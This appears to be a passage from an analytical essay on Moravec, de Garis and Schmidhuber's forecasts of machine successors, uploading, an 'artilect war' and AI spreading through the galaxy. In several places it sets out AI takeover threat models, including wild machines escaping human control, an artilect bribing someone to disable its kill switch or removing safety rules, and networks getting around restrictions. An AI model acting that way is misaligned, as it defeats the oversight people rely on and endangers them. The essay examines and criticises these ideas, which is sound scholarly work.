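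Once free, the machines would compete for matter and sunlight. Moravec expected little actual fighting, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Instead, they would try to outthink one another, and would make themselves smaller and smaller to get more thinking out of the same material. In Blair's interview he compares the machines at the edge of the region they occupy to frontiersmen and those in the interior to white-collar workers. The interior machines have no room to expand, and any idle matter would be more useful to them as part of a computer. Eventually the interior becomes almost pure computation, a "cyberspace" inside a shell of robots, and the shell expands toward Earth.

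### Preserve, takeover, simulation

Moravec described what would happen to people differently at different times.

| Date | Source | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* | Machines leave them behind, but carry off enough information about human minds and genes to rebuild a human community |
| 1991 | *The Universal Robot* | They keep the Earth as "a nature preserve subsidized from space" |
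| About 1993 | Draft book excerpted by Blair | Machine minds absorb them, and they live on in simulation without noticing |
| 1995 | Interview with Platt | Machines take over the Earth, and can later re-create everyone in simulation |
| 2000 | *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* | They have a comfortable retirement "before we fade away" |

Most of these are stages of a single story. The retirement comes before the machines return from space, and the simulation comes afterward. In 2000 Moravec described the retirement and the disappearance in consecutive paragraphs and saw no conflict between them. The exception is the 1991 version, in which the meek inherit the Earth while the machines expand into the rest of the universe, with no hint that they will come back. By 1993 he expected them to return. He seems to have changed his mind about whether the preserve would last, but not about whether people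 would lose the leading role.

Moravec told Platt that humanity wouldn't last long once the machines wanted the planet, but that the takeover would be "swift and painless" because the machines would be so far ahead of us that we wouldn't know what hit us. That lead might make the takeover swift, but not painless. Animals don't understand bulldozers, and many die slowly after losing their habitat. A painless takeover would require the machines to care whether they hurt us. Moravec did think they would be interested in us, as we are interested in the origins of life on Earth. But they could satisfy that interest with good records, and our own curiosity about early life has not led us to protect bacteria.

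The simulation is the happier part of the ending. Moravec thought that it would cost the machines very little to re-create our whole civilization, down to the atoms, and he had done some arithmetic on the storage. Physics sets a limit, called the Bekenstein bound, on how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. By his reckoning, the matter in a single human body could at this limit hold a quadrillion individuals, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind. This is the equivalent of

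10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁰ human minds.

He allowed a thousand times more storage for a person's body and surroundings, which still leaves room for 10²⁷ people. Nobody knows how to build anything close to this limit, but machines with a millionth of a billionth of that capacity could still hold everyone now alive.

Finding out what to put in the simulation would be much harder. In the draft that Blair excerpts, the machines memorize whatever they absorb, so they could record living people directly. In 1995 Moravec also wanted them to reconstruct the past by tracing atomic events backward in time. But much of the evidence has left the Earth as light and heat, and nothing can catch up with it. The machines would have to guess the rest, and the people they produced might only resemble the originals.

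Moravec reasoned that if the machines re-create our world *N* times and the original happened only once, a person who can't tell which version he is in has one chance in *N* + 1 of being in the original. He told Platt that the chance of things being as they seem was therefore "essentially negligible". The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a better-known argument of this kind in 2003. Moravec's version assumes that the machines will exist and will run the simulations. It also undermines the forecast it is based on, because if our world is a simulation, the history of computing that he plotted is part of the simulation too.

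Moravec was cheerful about this. He asked Platt whether we really wanted more millennia of "the same old human soap opera". It is a little strange, then, that in his happy ending the machines re-create human life any number of times.

### Joining the machines

In 1991 Moravec admitted that life on the preserve might seem pointless if people had to spend it listening to their brilliant machine descendants explain new discoveries in baby talk. For those who felt this way, he proposed an operation he had first described in 1978, which he called transmigration.

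In the 1978 version, the patient lies awake beside a computer that has no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and studies a clump of about a hundred neurons. It writes a program that behaves like the clump and feeds the program the same signals. The patient holds a button that switches between the neurons and the program. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the clump and goes on to the next. Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, so the procedure would take about 400 million rounds. In *The Universal Robot*, the surgeon works through the brain layer by layer instead. When it lifts its hand out of the empty skull, the old body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes in a new one.

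Moravec meant the gradual procedure to show that a person can survive the loss of the whole brain. If a device takes over the work of a hundred neurons and the patient can't tell the difference, it is hard to believe that the patient has died and been replaced by somebody else. The same is true of the next hundred, and if no round ends the patient's life, he should still be there when the last neurons are gone. Moravec had argued this way since high school, when another student insisted that no machine could be truly human. Moravec asked at what point the humanness would disappear if somebody replaced a person's neurons one at a time. In *Mind Children* he used the name pattern-identity for the view behind this argument, that a person is a pattern of activity, not the material that carries it.

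Arguments built from tiny steps can go wrong, because a difference too small to notice may become large after 400 million repetitions. In the 1991 version, the surgeon stops adjusting each program when the match is "nearly perfect", though better engineering might solve that problem.

A more serious objection is that the operation copies the patient and slowly destroys the original. In the 1991 version, each layer of the brain keeps receiving signals and reacting as before after the computer has taken over its work, until the surgeon cuts it away. If the surgeon left the tissue in place, the result would be a computer that remembered being the patient and a complete living brain that still reacted to everything but could no longer speak or move. It would be natural to say that the patient was still inside the skull, and in that case removing the tissue kills him, even if the computer carries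 on smoothly.

Moravec's 1978 essay makes the difficulty worse, because he says the finished program can be copied to give two or more "thinking, feeling versions of you". Two copies who live separate lives are two people, so they can't both be the one person who lay down on the operating table. A believer in pattern-identity can reply that this doesn't matter, since what we want from survival is for somebody to continue with our memories and plans, and two such people are no worse than one. The reply is consistent, but it gives up the claim that made the operation attractive, which is that *you* wake up in the new body. Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list the pseudonymous writer drew up with the help of language models, includes the question of whether gradual replacement solves the problem of identity or just makes the copy easier to accept. The second answer seems closer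 to the truth, because the story shows that the patient would notice nothing but doesn't show that there is only one patient.

Even a successful upload might not remain the same person for long. In Moravec's scenario, the patient speeds up his new mind 10,000 times, so that an hour's conversation with an old friend would seem to last more than a year. He then alters his capacity for boredom and adds memory. In 1978 Moravec went further and predicted that people would exchange skills and memories until each of them remembered mostly other people's experiences, and "the very concept of you" became fuzzy. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), he wrote that, depending on your point of view, humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something quite new.

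By then he no longer wanted the transformed people to live near ordinary humans. Blair reports that he called them "Exes" and expected them to live in space, in strange bodies such as giant robotic bushes with trillions of tiny fingers. In *Robot*, people who want superhuman minds have to leave the Earth, because Moravec considered such minds too dangerous to live among ordinary humans. The rule makes sense on his premises, because engineers could choose a robot's motives, but an uploaded person would keep the Stone Age motives that he blamed for so much of our unhappiness. Under this rule, uploading could not help humanity keep its place on Earth.

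### Tame machines and wild ones

Moravec's confidence in robots depended on their keeping the motives people gave them. In *Robot* he still described them as sharing "our goals and values". But in his scenario, the machines that inherit the universe are the ones that escape human control and then compete with one another for a very long time.

Moravec came closest to facing this in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. He distinguishes "tame" superintelligences, which people could create and induce to look after them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond our constraints. He compares the tame ones to children who can be persuaded to care for elderly parents. He says this arrangement needs planning and diligent maintenance, but that the future belongs to the wild ones.

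So the machines most likely to share our values would not be our heirs. A wild machine might keep some of our values if they helped it compete, or at least did no harm. Curiosity could well survive, and perhaps honesty toward trading partners. Kindness to helpless creatures on a valuable planet seems much less likely to last. Moravec could have said that the wild machines would be worthy successors whatever they cared about, but then his argument would no longer depend on their sharing our goals and values.

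Moravec agreed to an interview in April 2026, after about two decades of few public appearances. He was 77 and largely confined to a recliner by an autoimmune disease. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he thinks AI is roughly on the schedule he predicted, but says he was wrong about how it would work. He had expected programmers to write the machines' motives in detail. Today's neural networks instead develop their abilities from data, and he has noticed that they get around the restrictions people put on them. He doesn't expect such restrictions to work very well, and says people will have to make way for the machines in any case.

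Moravec has therefore lost his main reason for thinking that the machines would take after us, but he is as calm as ever. When asked how he felt about humanity's replacement, he recalled a debate in Germany at which Weizenbaum called the idea, in effect, genocide against biological humans. The audience sided with Weizenbaum, but Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts forever. No person lasts forever either, and we don't usually think this makes it all right to hasten anyone's death. The fact that every species dies out is a reason to be resigned to an extinction that nobody can prevent, but in 1995 Moravec had thought that people could still shape this one.

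He doesn't want to upload himself either. Huxiu reports that he never expected to live long enough to have the chance, and that he now thinks it sounds uncomfortable and rather painful.

### *Mind Children* in 2026

Critics of *Mind Children* have often read it as a plan to get rid of people. The New Atlantis essay *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, subtitled "On the project to make human beings extinct", opens with Moravec's forecast of a world in which humanity has been swept away by cultural change and usurped by its "own artificial progeny". In the same passage, Moravec says that what awaits us is "not oblivion". *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) treats him and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as sources of a dream of technology freeing the mind from an imperfect body.

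The idea of uploading has reached Silicon Valley. Laura Spinney's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (The Guardian, 31 May 2026) begins with a dinner party for people who work in AI. According to a European researcher who was there and paraphrased the host's speech for Spinney, the host marveled that they were the last generation who would need to think about having biological children, because they could upload their consciousnesses instead. This treats uploading as a substitute for having children, but Moravec kept the two ideas separate. His mind children were new beings who would succeed us, while uploading was for people who didn't want to be succeeded. At best, uploading lets a person survive, without creating anyone new.

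The economist Robin Hanson stays closer to the original idea. He argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that people should let their artificial heirs adapt to new conditions and decide for themselves what to become. Hanson doesn't ask these descendants to keep our values, so his view avoids the tension in Moravec's account. He complains that fear has held back technologies such as nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and thinks that with less restraint we might have had a few more accidents but a better world overall. He may be right about nuclear energy, but people were still in charge after every nuclear accident and could change the rules. They may not be able to change anything if they free their successors and regret it.

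## Why did Hugo de Garis want machines that he feared would bring a war?

De Garis wanted people to build godlike machines because he believed it would be a cosmic tragedy if nobody ever did. He was trying to build early versions himself. Moravec expected humanity to have a long, comfortable retirement before machines replaced it, but de Garis thought the machines might well exterminate us, and that people would probably fight a war over whether to build them, killing billions.

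De Garis came to AI late. Born in Sydney in 1947, he studied mathematics and physics, worked with computers in industry, and went back to university at forty because he was bored. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), an article for AI Magazine, he predicted that within a generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them. He called the resulting machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect", and asked whether artilects or people were to be the dominant species. He later called this the question of species dominance, and expected it to divide people in the twenty-first century even more bitterly than the ownership of capital had in the twentieth.

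*The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written for a philosophy journal, describes the two sides of the quarrel. Cosmists want to let artilects evolve as they wish, and "Terras", whom he later renamed Terrans, want to stop them. De Garis asked whether humanity might have a moral duty to begin the next phase of evolution, but he didn't answer, and he refused to take a side for about ten years. After friends accused him of hypocrisy, he declared himself a Cosmist in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a manuscript that became a book in 2005 and that he condensed into a conference paper of the same name in 2008.

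### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

Cosmists point out that people live for about eighty years on one small planet, in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. They argue that an artilect could live forever, travel among those stars and understand things that we can't. Building one would also satisfy a religious longing. De Garis regards traditional religions as superstition, but he admits to feeling the need behind them, more strongly since the deaths of his second wife and several friends. The artilect is a god he can believe in, because people could make it. He also wanted to leave something behind, as the pharaohs did, and thought an artilect would make "a magnificent pyramid".

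His remaining arguments for Cosmism mostly explain why it will be hard to stop, and they could all be true even if artilects were not worth having. He says that curiosity is in our genes, that intelligent robots will become the world's largest industry, and that neither the United States nor China will let the other have smarter weapons. De Garis describes the economic and military arguments as passive ones that will work without help from Cosmist intellectuals.

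Terrans care most about risk. De Garis points out that we swat mosquitoes even though each one is an astonishing piece of molecular engineering. Artilects might come to regard us as we regard mosquitoes, and the only certain protection is never to build them.

De Garis gave the Terrans a strong technical argument from his own laboratory. He designed neural circuits by what he called evolutionary engineering. He produced many versions of a circuit, tested them, kept the best, altered those at random and repeated the cycle, usually without trying to find out how the successful circuits worked. He thought this was the only way to build anything as complicated as a brain, and that nobody could predict how the result would treat people. So he dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans. Random changes could undo such a rule, and a sufficiently intelligent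 machine could remove it. He didn't trust a kill switch either, because an artilect could bribe somebody to disable it, perhaps with a cure for cancer.

The Terrans' best argument may be the one de Garis calls "Cosmist inconsideration". A person can reasonably risk his own life for a religious ideal, but Cosmists would be risking everybody's. Even if they moved to a distant planet, the artilects could come back. This argument doesn't require extermination to be likely, and de Garis has no real answer to it except that humanity should have the chance to choose.

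The third camp, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. In 2001, de Garis treated them mainly as a branch of the Cosmists to keep his story simple, but he gave them a separate place in the 2008 paper. Some of them hope to prevent the conflict, because if everyone became an artilect, there would be no humans left to displace.

Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics professor, held a similar view at about the same time. According to *Slaves of the machines* in Times Higher Education, he argued that intelligence had let humans dominate other species, that machines would soon dominate us in the same way, and that our only hope was to become cyborgs.

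De Garis thought this naive, because it would work only if everybody converted at the same rate, and millions of people would refuse. He also doubted that those who converted would still be human. He estimated that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a brain. He argued that a mother who put such a grain into her baby's head would in effect have killed the child, because only about a trillionth of its thinking would be human. The fraction alone doesn't prove this, since a woman who learns physics and five languages hasn't lost herself because her childhood now takes up a smaller share of her mind. But de Garis applied the same reasoning to his own dream of becoming a god, and concluded that he might as well build an artilect from scratch and treat it as his child. He came to something like Moravec's idea of mind children because he doubted that a person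 could survive conversion.

### How godlike?

The word "godlike" came from arithmetic. De Garis gives the brain 100 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 connections, or synapses, and each synapse a maximum rate of about 10 bits per second:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses × 10 bits per second = 10¹⁶ bits per second.

For the artilect, he assumes that engineers will eventually store one bit on each atom. An object that fits in the hand contains about a trillion trillion atoms, and he assumes that each can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second:

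10²⁴ atoms × 10¹⁵ switches per second = 10³⁹ bits per second.

He rounds this up to 10⁴⁰. An artilect the size of an asteroid would do far more.

| System | Bits per second | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Handheld artilect | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ times faster |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ times faster |

Seven years earlier, in the essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), he had put the figure for the asteroid at 10⁵⁵, which is a thousand times higher, though a difference of that size hardly matters in this sort of calculation.

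De Garis's engineering is speculative. He expected memory to store one bit per atom by about 2020, but no commercial memory comes close in 2026. Heat is another obstacle. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a handheld device that erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off more than a million times the power humanity uses. He knew that such a machine would explode, and relied on reversible computing, which doesn't erase information and so needn't, in principle, give off this heat.

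Even if somebody built the device, we couldn't judge its intelligence from these numbers, which measure only how often its parts change state. The atoms in a cup of tea collide trillions of times a second without producing thought. The comparison is also uneven, because de Garis counts signals between cells in the brain but changes in single atoms in the artilect.

The useful work a computer does often grows much more slowly than its speed. A chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possible line must do about 35 times as much work for each additional turn it looks ahead. A computer 10²⁴ times faster could look only about 16 turns further, or eight moves for each player. A better method of choosing which lines to examine can help more than such an increase in speed.

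De Garis conceded part of this in 2001, when he wrote that massive speed and size are necessary for massive intelligence but don't guarantee it. In 2008 he added that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ bits per second and still far from intelligent. He expected neuroscience to supply the missing knowledge, which was a reasonable hope. But if a machine can match the brain's speed and still be far less intelligent, a machine 10³⁶ times faster may not be even twice as intelligent.

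### "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist"

In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis calls himself a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private, meaning that he wanted the artilects but felt obliged to warn people about them. A complete Cosmist, he said, would have kept quiet and got on with the work. He wanted humanity to be free to stop the Cosmists if most people chose to. He would have been proud to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, but the thought of being the father of "gigadeath", his word for the deaths of billions, horrified him. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he had lived for years with its effects on his wife.

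De Garis didn't think he should stop his own work yet. He expected artificial brains to take decades to approach human intelligence, and in the meantime to clean houses, teach children and make everyone richer. Continuing the work would be sensible if people could be sure of stopping in time, but he also argued that the industry's growth would make stopping ever harder, a process he called "creeping Cosmism". Each year of research that he defended as harmless would therefore reduce the freedom he wanted humanity to have.

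In a profile titled *Hugo de Garis*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called him a "seething, bubbling mass of contradictions". Goertzel compared him with Bill Joy and Jaron Lanier, computer scientists who had also warned about technology but whose projects were only indirectly related to what they feared. De Garis, by contrast, was building artificial brains while warning that this work might destroy the world.

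It is less clear how many deaths he would have accepted. In the essay, de Garis says he would find the extinction of humanity a lesser tragedy than never seeing the birth of the artilects. He adds that this sounds monstrous and is monstrous in human terms. In the manuscript, he denies being the kind of fanatic who could calmly sacrifice a billion people for one artilect. He also asks whether he would continue if he were certain that his work would lead to billions of deaths. He says his "cold Cosmist side" would go ahead, but he finds the idea "totally repulsive" and leaves the question open.

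These statements don't quite contradict each other. Many people think that five deaths are worse than one but would refuse to kill one person to save five. De Garis could likewise have thought that a world without artilects would be worse than a world without humans, yet refused to kill anyone to bring artilects into existence. But he didn't draw this distinction, and he did think it acceptable to risk human extinction to build them. This sets him apart from people who welcome machine successors because they expect a benign handover.

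### The alien and the bacteria

De Garis explains his reasons for wanting artilects with a story about a godlike alien that visits the Earth three billion years ago, when the most advanced living things are bacteria. The alien alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything with more than one cell. There will never be plants, animals or people, and nobody will write Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. De Garis expects us to see this as a tragedy, even though the rise of larger creatures, which ate bacteria in vast numbers, was "no picnic for the bacteria". He argues that if we refuse to build artilects, we may prevent achievements as far beyond us as Beethoven's Ninth is beyond a microbe.

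The story does show that the absence of good things can matter even when nobody suffers from it. It seems a pity if the alien prevents the symphony, even though nobody would have been around to miss it. Someone who cares only about harm to existing creatures will find this hard to explain.

It is much less persuasive as an argument for risking human lives. As far as anyone knows, bacteria have no hopes or feelings, so they could not care about dying. Suppose instead that humans could arise only if an earlier civilization of gentle, thoughtful creatures who loved their children all died. We might be glad to exist, but few of us would say that they had been obliged to make way for us. Bacteria also did not have to die out for humans to arise, and they still flourish, many of them inside our bodies.

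The alien's act is also permanent, whereas people who decline to build artilects in this century could change their minds in the next, when they might know how to do it safely. Waiting a few hundred years would hardly be a cosmic tragedy on the anecdote's scale of three billion years, but people could never reverse extinction. De Garis often omits the option of waiting, and describes a binary choice between building gods and freezing evolution at a "puny human level".

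### What is an artilect worth?

De Garis also put a number on an artilect's value. In the manuscript, his Cosmists say that one artilect is worth a trillion trillion humans, and in the essay he himself says that it would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion. He doesn't derive either number, but they match his ratios of artilect speed to brain speed, 10²⁴ and 10³⁶, so he seems to have used speed as a measure of value.

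His belief that human lives are negligible because the universe is so large has the same weakness. The philosopher Frank Ramsey answered it in 1925, when he told a Cambridge discussion society that the size of the heavens didn't make him feel humble, because the stars can't think or love. Guy Kahane went further in a 2014 paper on cosmic insignificance, arguing that if we are the only intelligent life in the universe, we may be the most valuable thing in it, however small we are. De Garis could reply that we aren't alone, since he thought it almost certain that countless other civilizations had already built artilects. But if they had, one more artilect from our planet would matter little.

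The strongest defense of de Garis appeals to the capacities of artilects rather than their size. Most people think that a human life matters more than a mouse's, usually because humans have richer experiences, make plans and understand more of the world. If those capacities give a life its value, it would be a strange coincidence for value to stop increasing at exactly our level. An artilect might enjoy music we couldn't hear and friendships we couldn't imagine. In 2021 the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that some digital minds could gain far more well-being than humans from the same resources. If they are right, anyone who wants to maximize the world's well-being has a powerful reason to create such minds.

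De Garis's argument depends on the artilect having experiences, though, so Penrose's worry about insentient robots applies to the artilect too. A greater mind also doesn't obviously deserve proportionally more moral weight. We don't think Einstein's life was worth a hundred ordinary ones. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that the kind of moral status people have depends on reaching a threshold. On his view, a being far above the threshold wouldn't outrank the rest of us.

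Even if artilects would be worth more than humans, it doesn't follow that their value could make up for the deaths of people who already exist. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more pleasure from everything than we do that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, would have to sacrifice us all to it. He regarded this as a reason to reject utilitarianism. John Rawls had objected in 1971 that such reasoning ignores the distinction between persons. A greater benefit tomorrow can compensate a person for accepting pain today, but a benefit to one being doesn't compensate another who died to provide it.

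A utilitarian can reply that these are only intuitions, formed in a world without artilects. That reply is reasonable, but de Garis's numbers make it hard to accept. If one artilect is worth 10³⁶ people, even a project with one chance in 10²⁰ of producing it has an expected value of 10¹⁶ people, more than a million times as many as are alive. Any crank with a plausible-sounding plan could then claim the right to sacrifice the human race. De Garis recoiled from killing billions of people even if success were certain, which suggests that he didn't fully believe the figure either.

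The sacrifice also looks unnecessary because the universe is so large. If there are a trillion trillion stars, artilects could have almost all of them and leave us the Sun. Shulman and Bostrom favored arrangements under which humans and digital minds could both do well. De Garis feared that nobody could make the artilects keep to such an arrangement. That is a good reason to learn how before building them, and most Terrans would agree.

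### The war and the votes

De Garis predicted a war between people, and the artilects may not exist when it starts. In his fullest scenario, household machines grow steadily more intelligent until something goes badly wrong, and frightened voters force governments to ban further progress. The most determined Cosmists set up a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company, where they work on artilects and a terrible weapon. War begins when the Terrans find out. In the 2008 version, the Terrans seize power in a coup against a world government and begin a purge, and the Cosmists are ready for them. Both wars begin because the Terrans have to strike before the artilects become too powerful to stop.

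De Garis's account is consistent, but it depends on timing. He says that if machines went from the first signs of intelligence to rapid self-improvement in less than about five years, humans probably wouldn't have time to fight a war between themselves. He also expects nearly every government to side eventually with the Terrans. The Cosmists might then number only a few hundred, and billions could die only if the colony's weapon worked.

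De Garis took his estimate of the war's deaths from a graph. He plots about 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, then extends the curve to "billions" late in this century. The result depends on how he assumes deaths grow. If they grow by a constant percentage each year, a war in 2090 would kill about 4 billion people using his lower figure for the Second World War, or about 17 billion using his higher one, which is far more people than anyone expects to be alive then. If deaths grow by a constant number each year, the same figures imply between 100 and 210 million.

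Three wars are too few to show which curve is right, or whether there is a curve at all. De Garis left out the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which probably killed at least as many people as the First World War and would interrupt the smooth rise. No war since 1945 has killed anywhere near as many people as the Second World War. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analyzed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found no reliable upward or downward trend in their size. Modern weapons certainly could kill billions, but we know that from the number of nuclear warheads, not from the graph.

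De Garis was also gloomy because of how his audiences voted. After his talks he asked them whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that the machines might decide to wipe us out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually between 40% and 60% did, even when he described the horrors more vividly. He suspected at first that people were voting at random because the ideas were new to them, but decided that most of them were as torn as he was.

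The votes show that a fair number of people will say yes, at least in a lecture hall, but not that humanity would divide into two equal armies. People who attend a lecture on artificial brains are probably more sympathetic to them than the general public, and they had just heard an enthusiast describe godlike machines. They were also voting about a remote possibility, and their votes had no consequences for them. De Garis thought that most people would side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove". If he was right, the even split is little guide to how people would divide once the issue became pressing enough to cause a war.

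De Garis repeatedly expected public debate about artilects sooner than it came. In 2001 he hoped that intellectuals would be debating them vigorously by 2010. In *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), which introduces an interview with him two years after he retired to study mathematics, he expects species dominance to be a mainstream issue by 2014, with help from two Hollywood films.

### Gods without salvation

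In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci finds that popular books about robotics and AI share three features with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, longing for a new and heavenly one, and the belief that people will receive purified bodies in which to live there. In his account, the popular books appeal to the authority of science instead of revelation. He treats Moravec and Kurzweil as the main authors and de Garis as a supporting one.

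The alienation is clear in de Garis, who calls the Earth a prison and human life petty and banal. The war he forecast between two irreconcilable camps also sounds apocalyptic. He probably wouldn't have minded the comparison, since he offered Cosmism as a religion and compared the energy it might release to that of early Islam. A religious motive doesn't make his forecasts false, but it may explain why he was so ready to treat a very fast computer as an object of worship.

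But de Garis's views don't fit well with the most comforting part of a traditional apocalypse, the saving of the faithful. He didn't expect to live to see the artilects, doubted that anyone who became one would still be the same person, and feared that his grandchildren would die in the war.

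## Why does Jürgen Schmidhuber expect AI to spread through the galaxy, and why does he approve?

Schmidhuber expects AI to leave the Earth because nearly all the energy and matter it could use is elsewhere. He approves because he sees this expansion as the universe's next step toward greater complexity. Like Moravec, he imagines factories in the asteroid belt that build more factories, but he doesn't expect the machines to come back for the Earth, or people to fight a war over them. He thinks AI will mostly lose interest in human beings, and that this will keep us fairly safe.

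He came to the idea as a boy, when he wanted to be a physicist like Einstein but decided he could do more by building a machine that would become a better physicist than he was. He could then retire. His 1987 diploma thesis described programs that improve how they learn. In the 1990s he and his student Sepp Hochreiter developed long short-term memory, or LSTM, a neural network that can retain useful information over a long sequence. A speech recognizer needs this to tell "seven" from "eleven", because the two words end the same way. By 2017 Google was using LSTM for speech recognition, and Facebook was using it for 4.5 billion translations a day. Schmidhuber had been right about neural networks when few people were interested, which is a reason to consider his other predictions but not much evidence that AI will spread through the galaxy.

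### From cheap computing to robot factories

Schmidhuber gives his fullest argument in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay for Scientific American. It begins with the price of computing, which by his reckoning had fallen tenfold every five years since 1941. The largest LSTM networks then had about a billion connections, and he put the human cortex at 100,000 billion. At that rate, closing the 100,000-fold gap would take 25 years, so cheap networks the size of the cortex should arrive in about 2042. He expected cheap computers to match all ten billion human brains combined a few decades later, though on his trend that would take another 50 years.

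The sums are right, but they have the same weakness as Moravec's and de Garis's, because we can't infer what a machine can do from its size. Schmidhuber thinks the missing part is small. In a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said about ten lines of simplified code could contain the essence of intelligence. He expected AI to reach the level of a crow or a monkey first, and human level soon afterward, since evolution took only a few million years for that last step and computers are faster.

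As with Moravec's forecast, progress has not followed this order, and in 2026 no robot can find its way around a forest as a monkey does. When a twelve-year-old asked him what to study, Schmidhuber (2024) replied in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* that no robot could do what a boy of that age can do with a football, and advised him not to neglect his physical skills.

Schmidhuber now treats robots as the decisive step. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) argues that full self-improvement will require self-improving hardware as well as software. His reason, which he gave to Der Spiegel, is that once robots can operate the machines and tools that now need people, they can build more robots, creating what he calls a "civilization of machines" (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*).

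Such a civilization would want energy, and the Earth gets very little of the Sun's. The Earth's disc has an area of π*R*², where *R* is its radius of 6,371 kilometers. At the Earth's distance *d*, about 150 million kilometers, sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth's share is therefore

*R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Schmidhuber uses nearly the same figure, and he is right that anybody who wants much more sunlight has to go into space to collect it.

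His date for the factories is harder to believe. According to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he told an audience in 2016 that there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. One factory becomes a trillion after 40 doublings, so if the first one started work in 2035, the number would have to double every four and a half months. As of late 2026, nobody has built such a factory even on Earth. Schmidhuber was vaguer in 2017, saying only that the expansion would start this century.

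### How long would the galaxy take?

Schmidhuber had said that AI would colonize the galaxy a few million years after 2050, so Futurism's headline was wrong on this point. In April 2017 he still allowed a couple of million years, in a Guardian interview that Axios quoted. In a speech that June, reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he shortened the estimate to "a few hundred thousand years", and he repeated that figure in his Scientific American essay in November.

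The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so it is easy to see what speeds these estimates require.

| Average speed | Time to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|
| Speed of light | 100,000 years |
| One third of light speed | 300,000 years |
| One tenth of light speed | 1 million years |
| One thirtieth of light speed | 3 million years |
| Voyager 1 (17 kilometers per second) | 1.8 billion years |

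Starting from the Earth would shorten the longest journey by about a quarter, because we live roughly halfway out from the center of the galaxy. All of Schmidhuber's figures are physically possible, but the longer ones are more plausible because the machines have to stop along the way, which lowers their average speed. Suppose they travel at a tenth of light speed between stars 10 light-years apart, so that each journey takes 100 years. If they then spend 400 years building factories and new ships, they average 2% of light speed and need five million years to cross the galaxy.

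Schmidhuber also expects AIs to travel by radio. Unlike a person, an AI can travel without a body, as a signal from a transmitter to a computer that can run it. At the speed of light, it could cross the galaxy in 100,000 years. But this works only if the destination already has a receiver, and a ship has to carry the first one there. Radio would speed up travel within the region that machines had already settled, letting newer AIs quickly catch up with those that left earlier, but it wouldn't make the region grow any faster. In his essay Schmidhuber concedes that installing the transmitters and receivers will take considerable time, so he can't use radio to justify the shorter estimate.

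Schmidhuber is too optimistic about how far AI could spread beyond the galaxy. In the December 2018 *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AI would fill the entire visible universe within a few "eons", each as long as the universe's present age of 13.8 billion years. But the universe's expansion is accelerating, and even light that left today could never reach a galaxy now more than about 17 billion light-years away. The visible universe extends to about 46 billion light-years, so machines from Earth could only ever reach around 5% of its volume. That volume still contains billions of galaxies, and the correction makes little difference to his argument.

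### How artificial curiosity works

Schmidhuber expects AIs to explore because he expects them to be curious. Without curiosity, a machine could know where the Sun's energy goes and have no reason to follow it. He has been building a simple kind of curiosity into programs since 1990.

His system has two main parts. A model predicts what will happen next, and a controller chooses what to do. The system doesn't have to store anything the model can predict, so a better model makes for a shorter record of the past. Artificial curiosity rewards the controller for experiments that improve the model in this way:

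reward = *C*(old model, *h*) − *C*(new model, *h*).

Here *h* is everything the system has observed so far, including the latest experiment, and *C* is the number of bits it needs to record *h* using a given model. If recording *h* takes 1,000 bits with the old model and 900 with the new one, the reward is 100.

Both costs have to refer to the same history. Otherwise the controller could earn a reward by turning from a busy street to a blank wall, which takes few bits to record but teaches the system nothing. The cost should also include the length of the model, because otherwise the model could memorize the whole history and appear to reduce the cost to zero.

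| What the system watches | Bits with old model | Bits with new model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A wall it can already predict | 20 | 20 | 0 |
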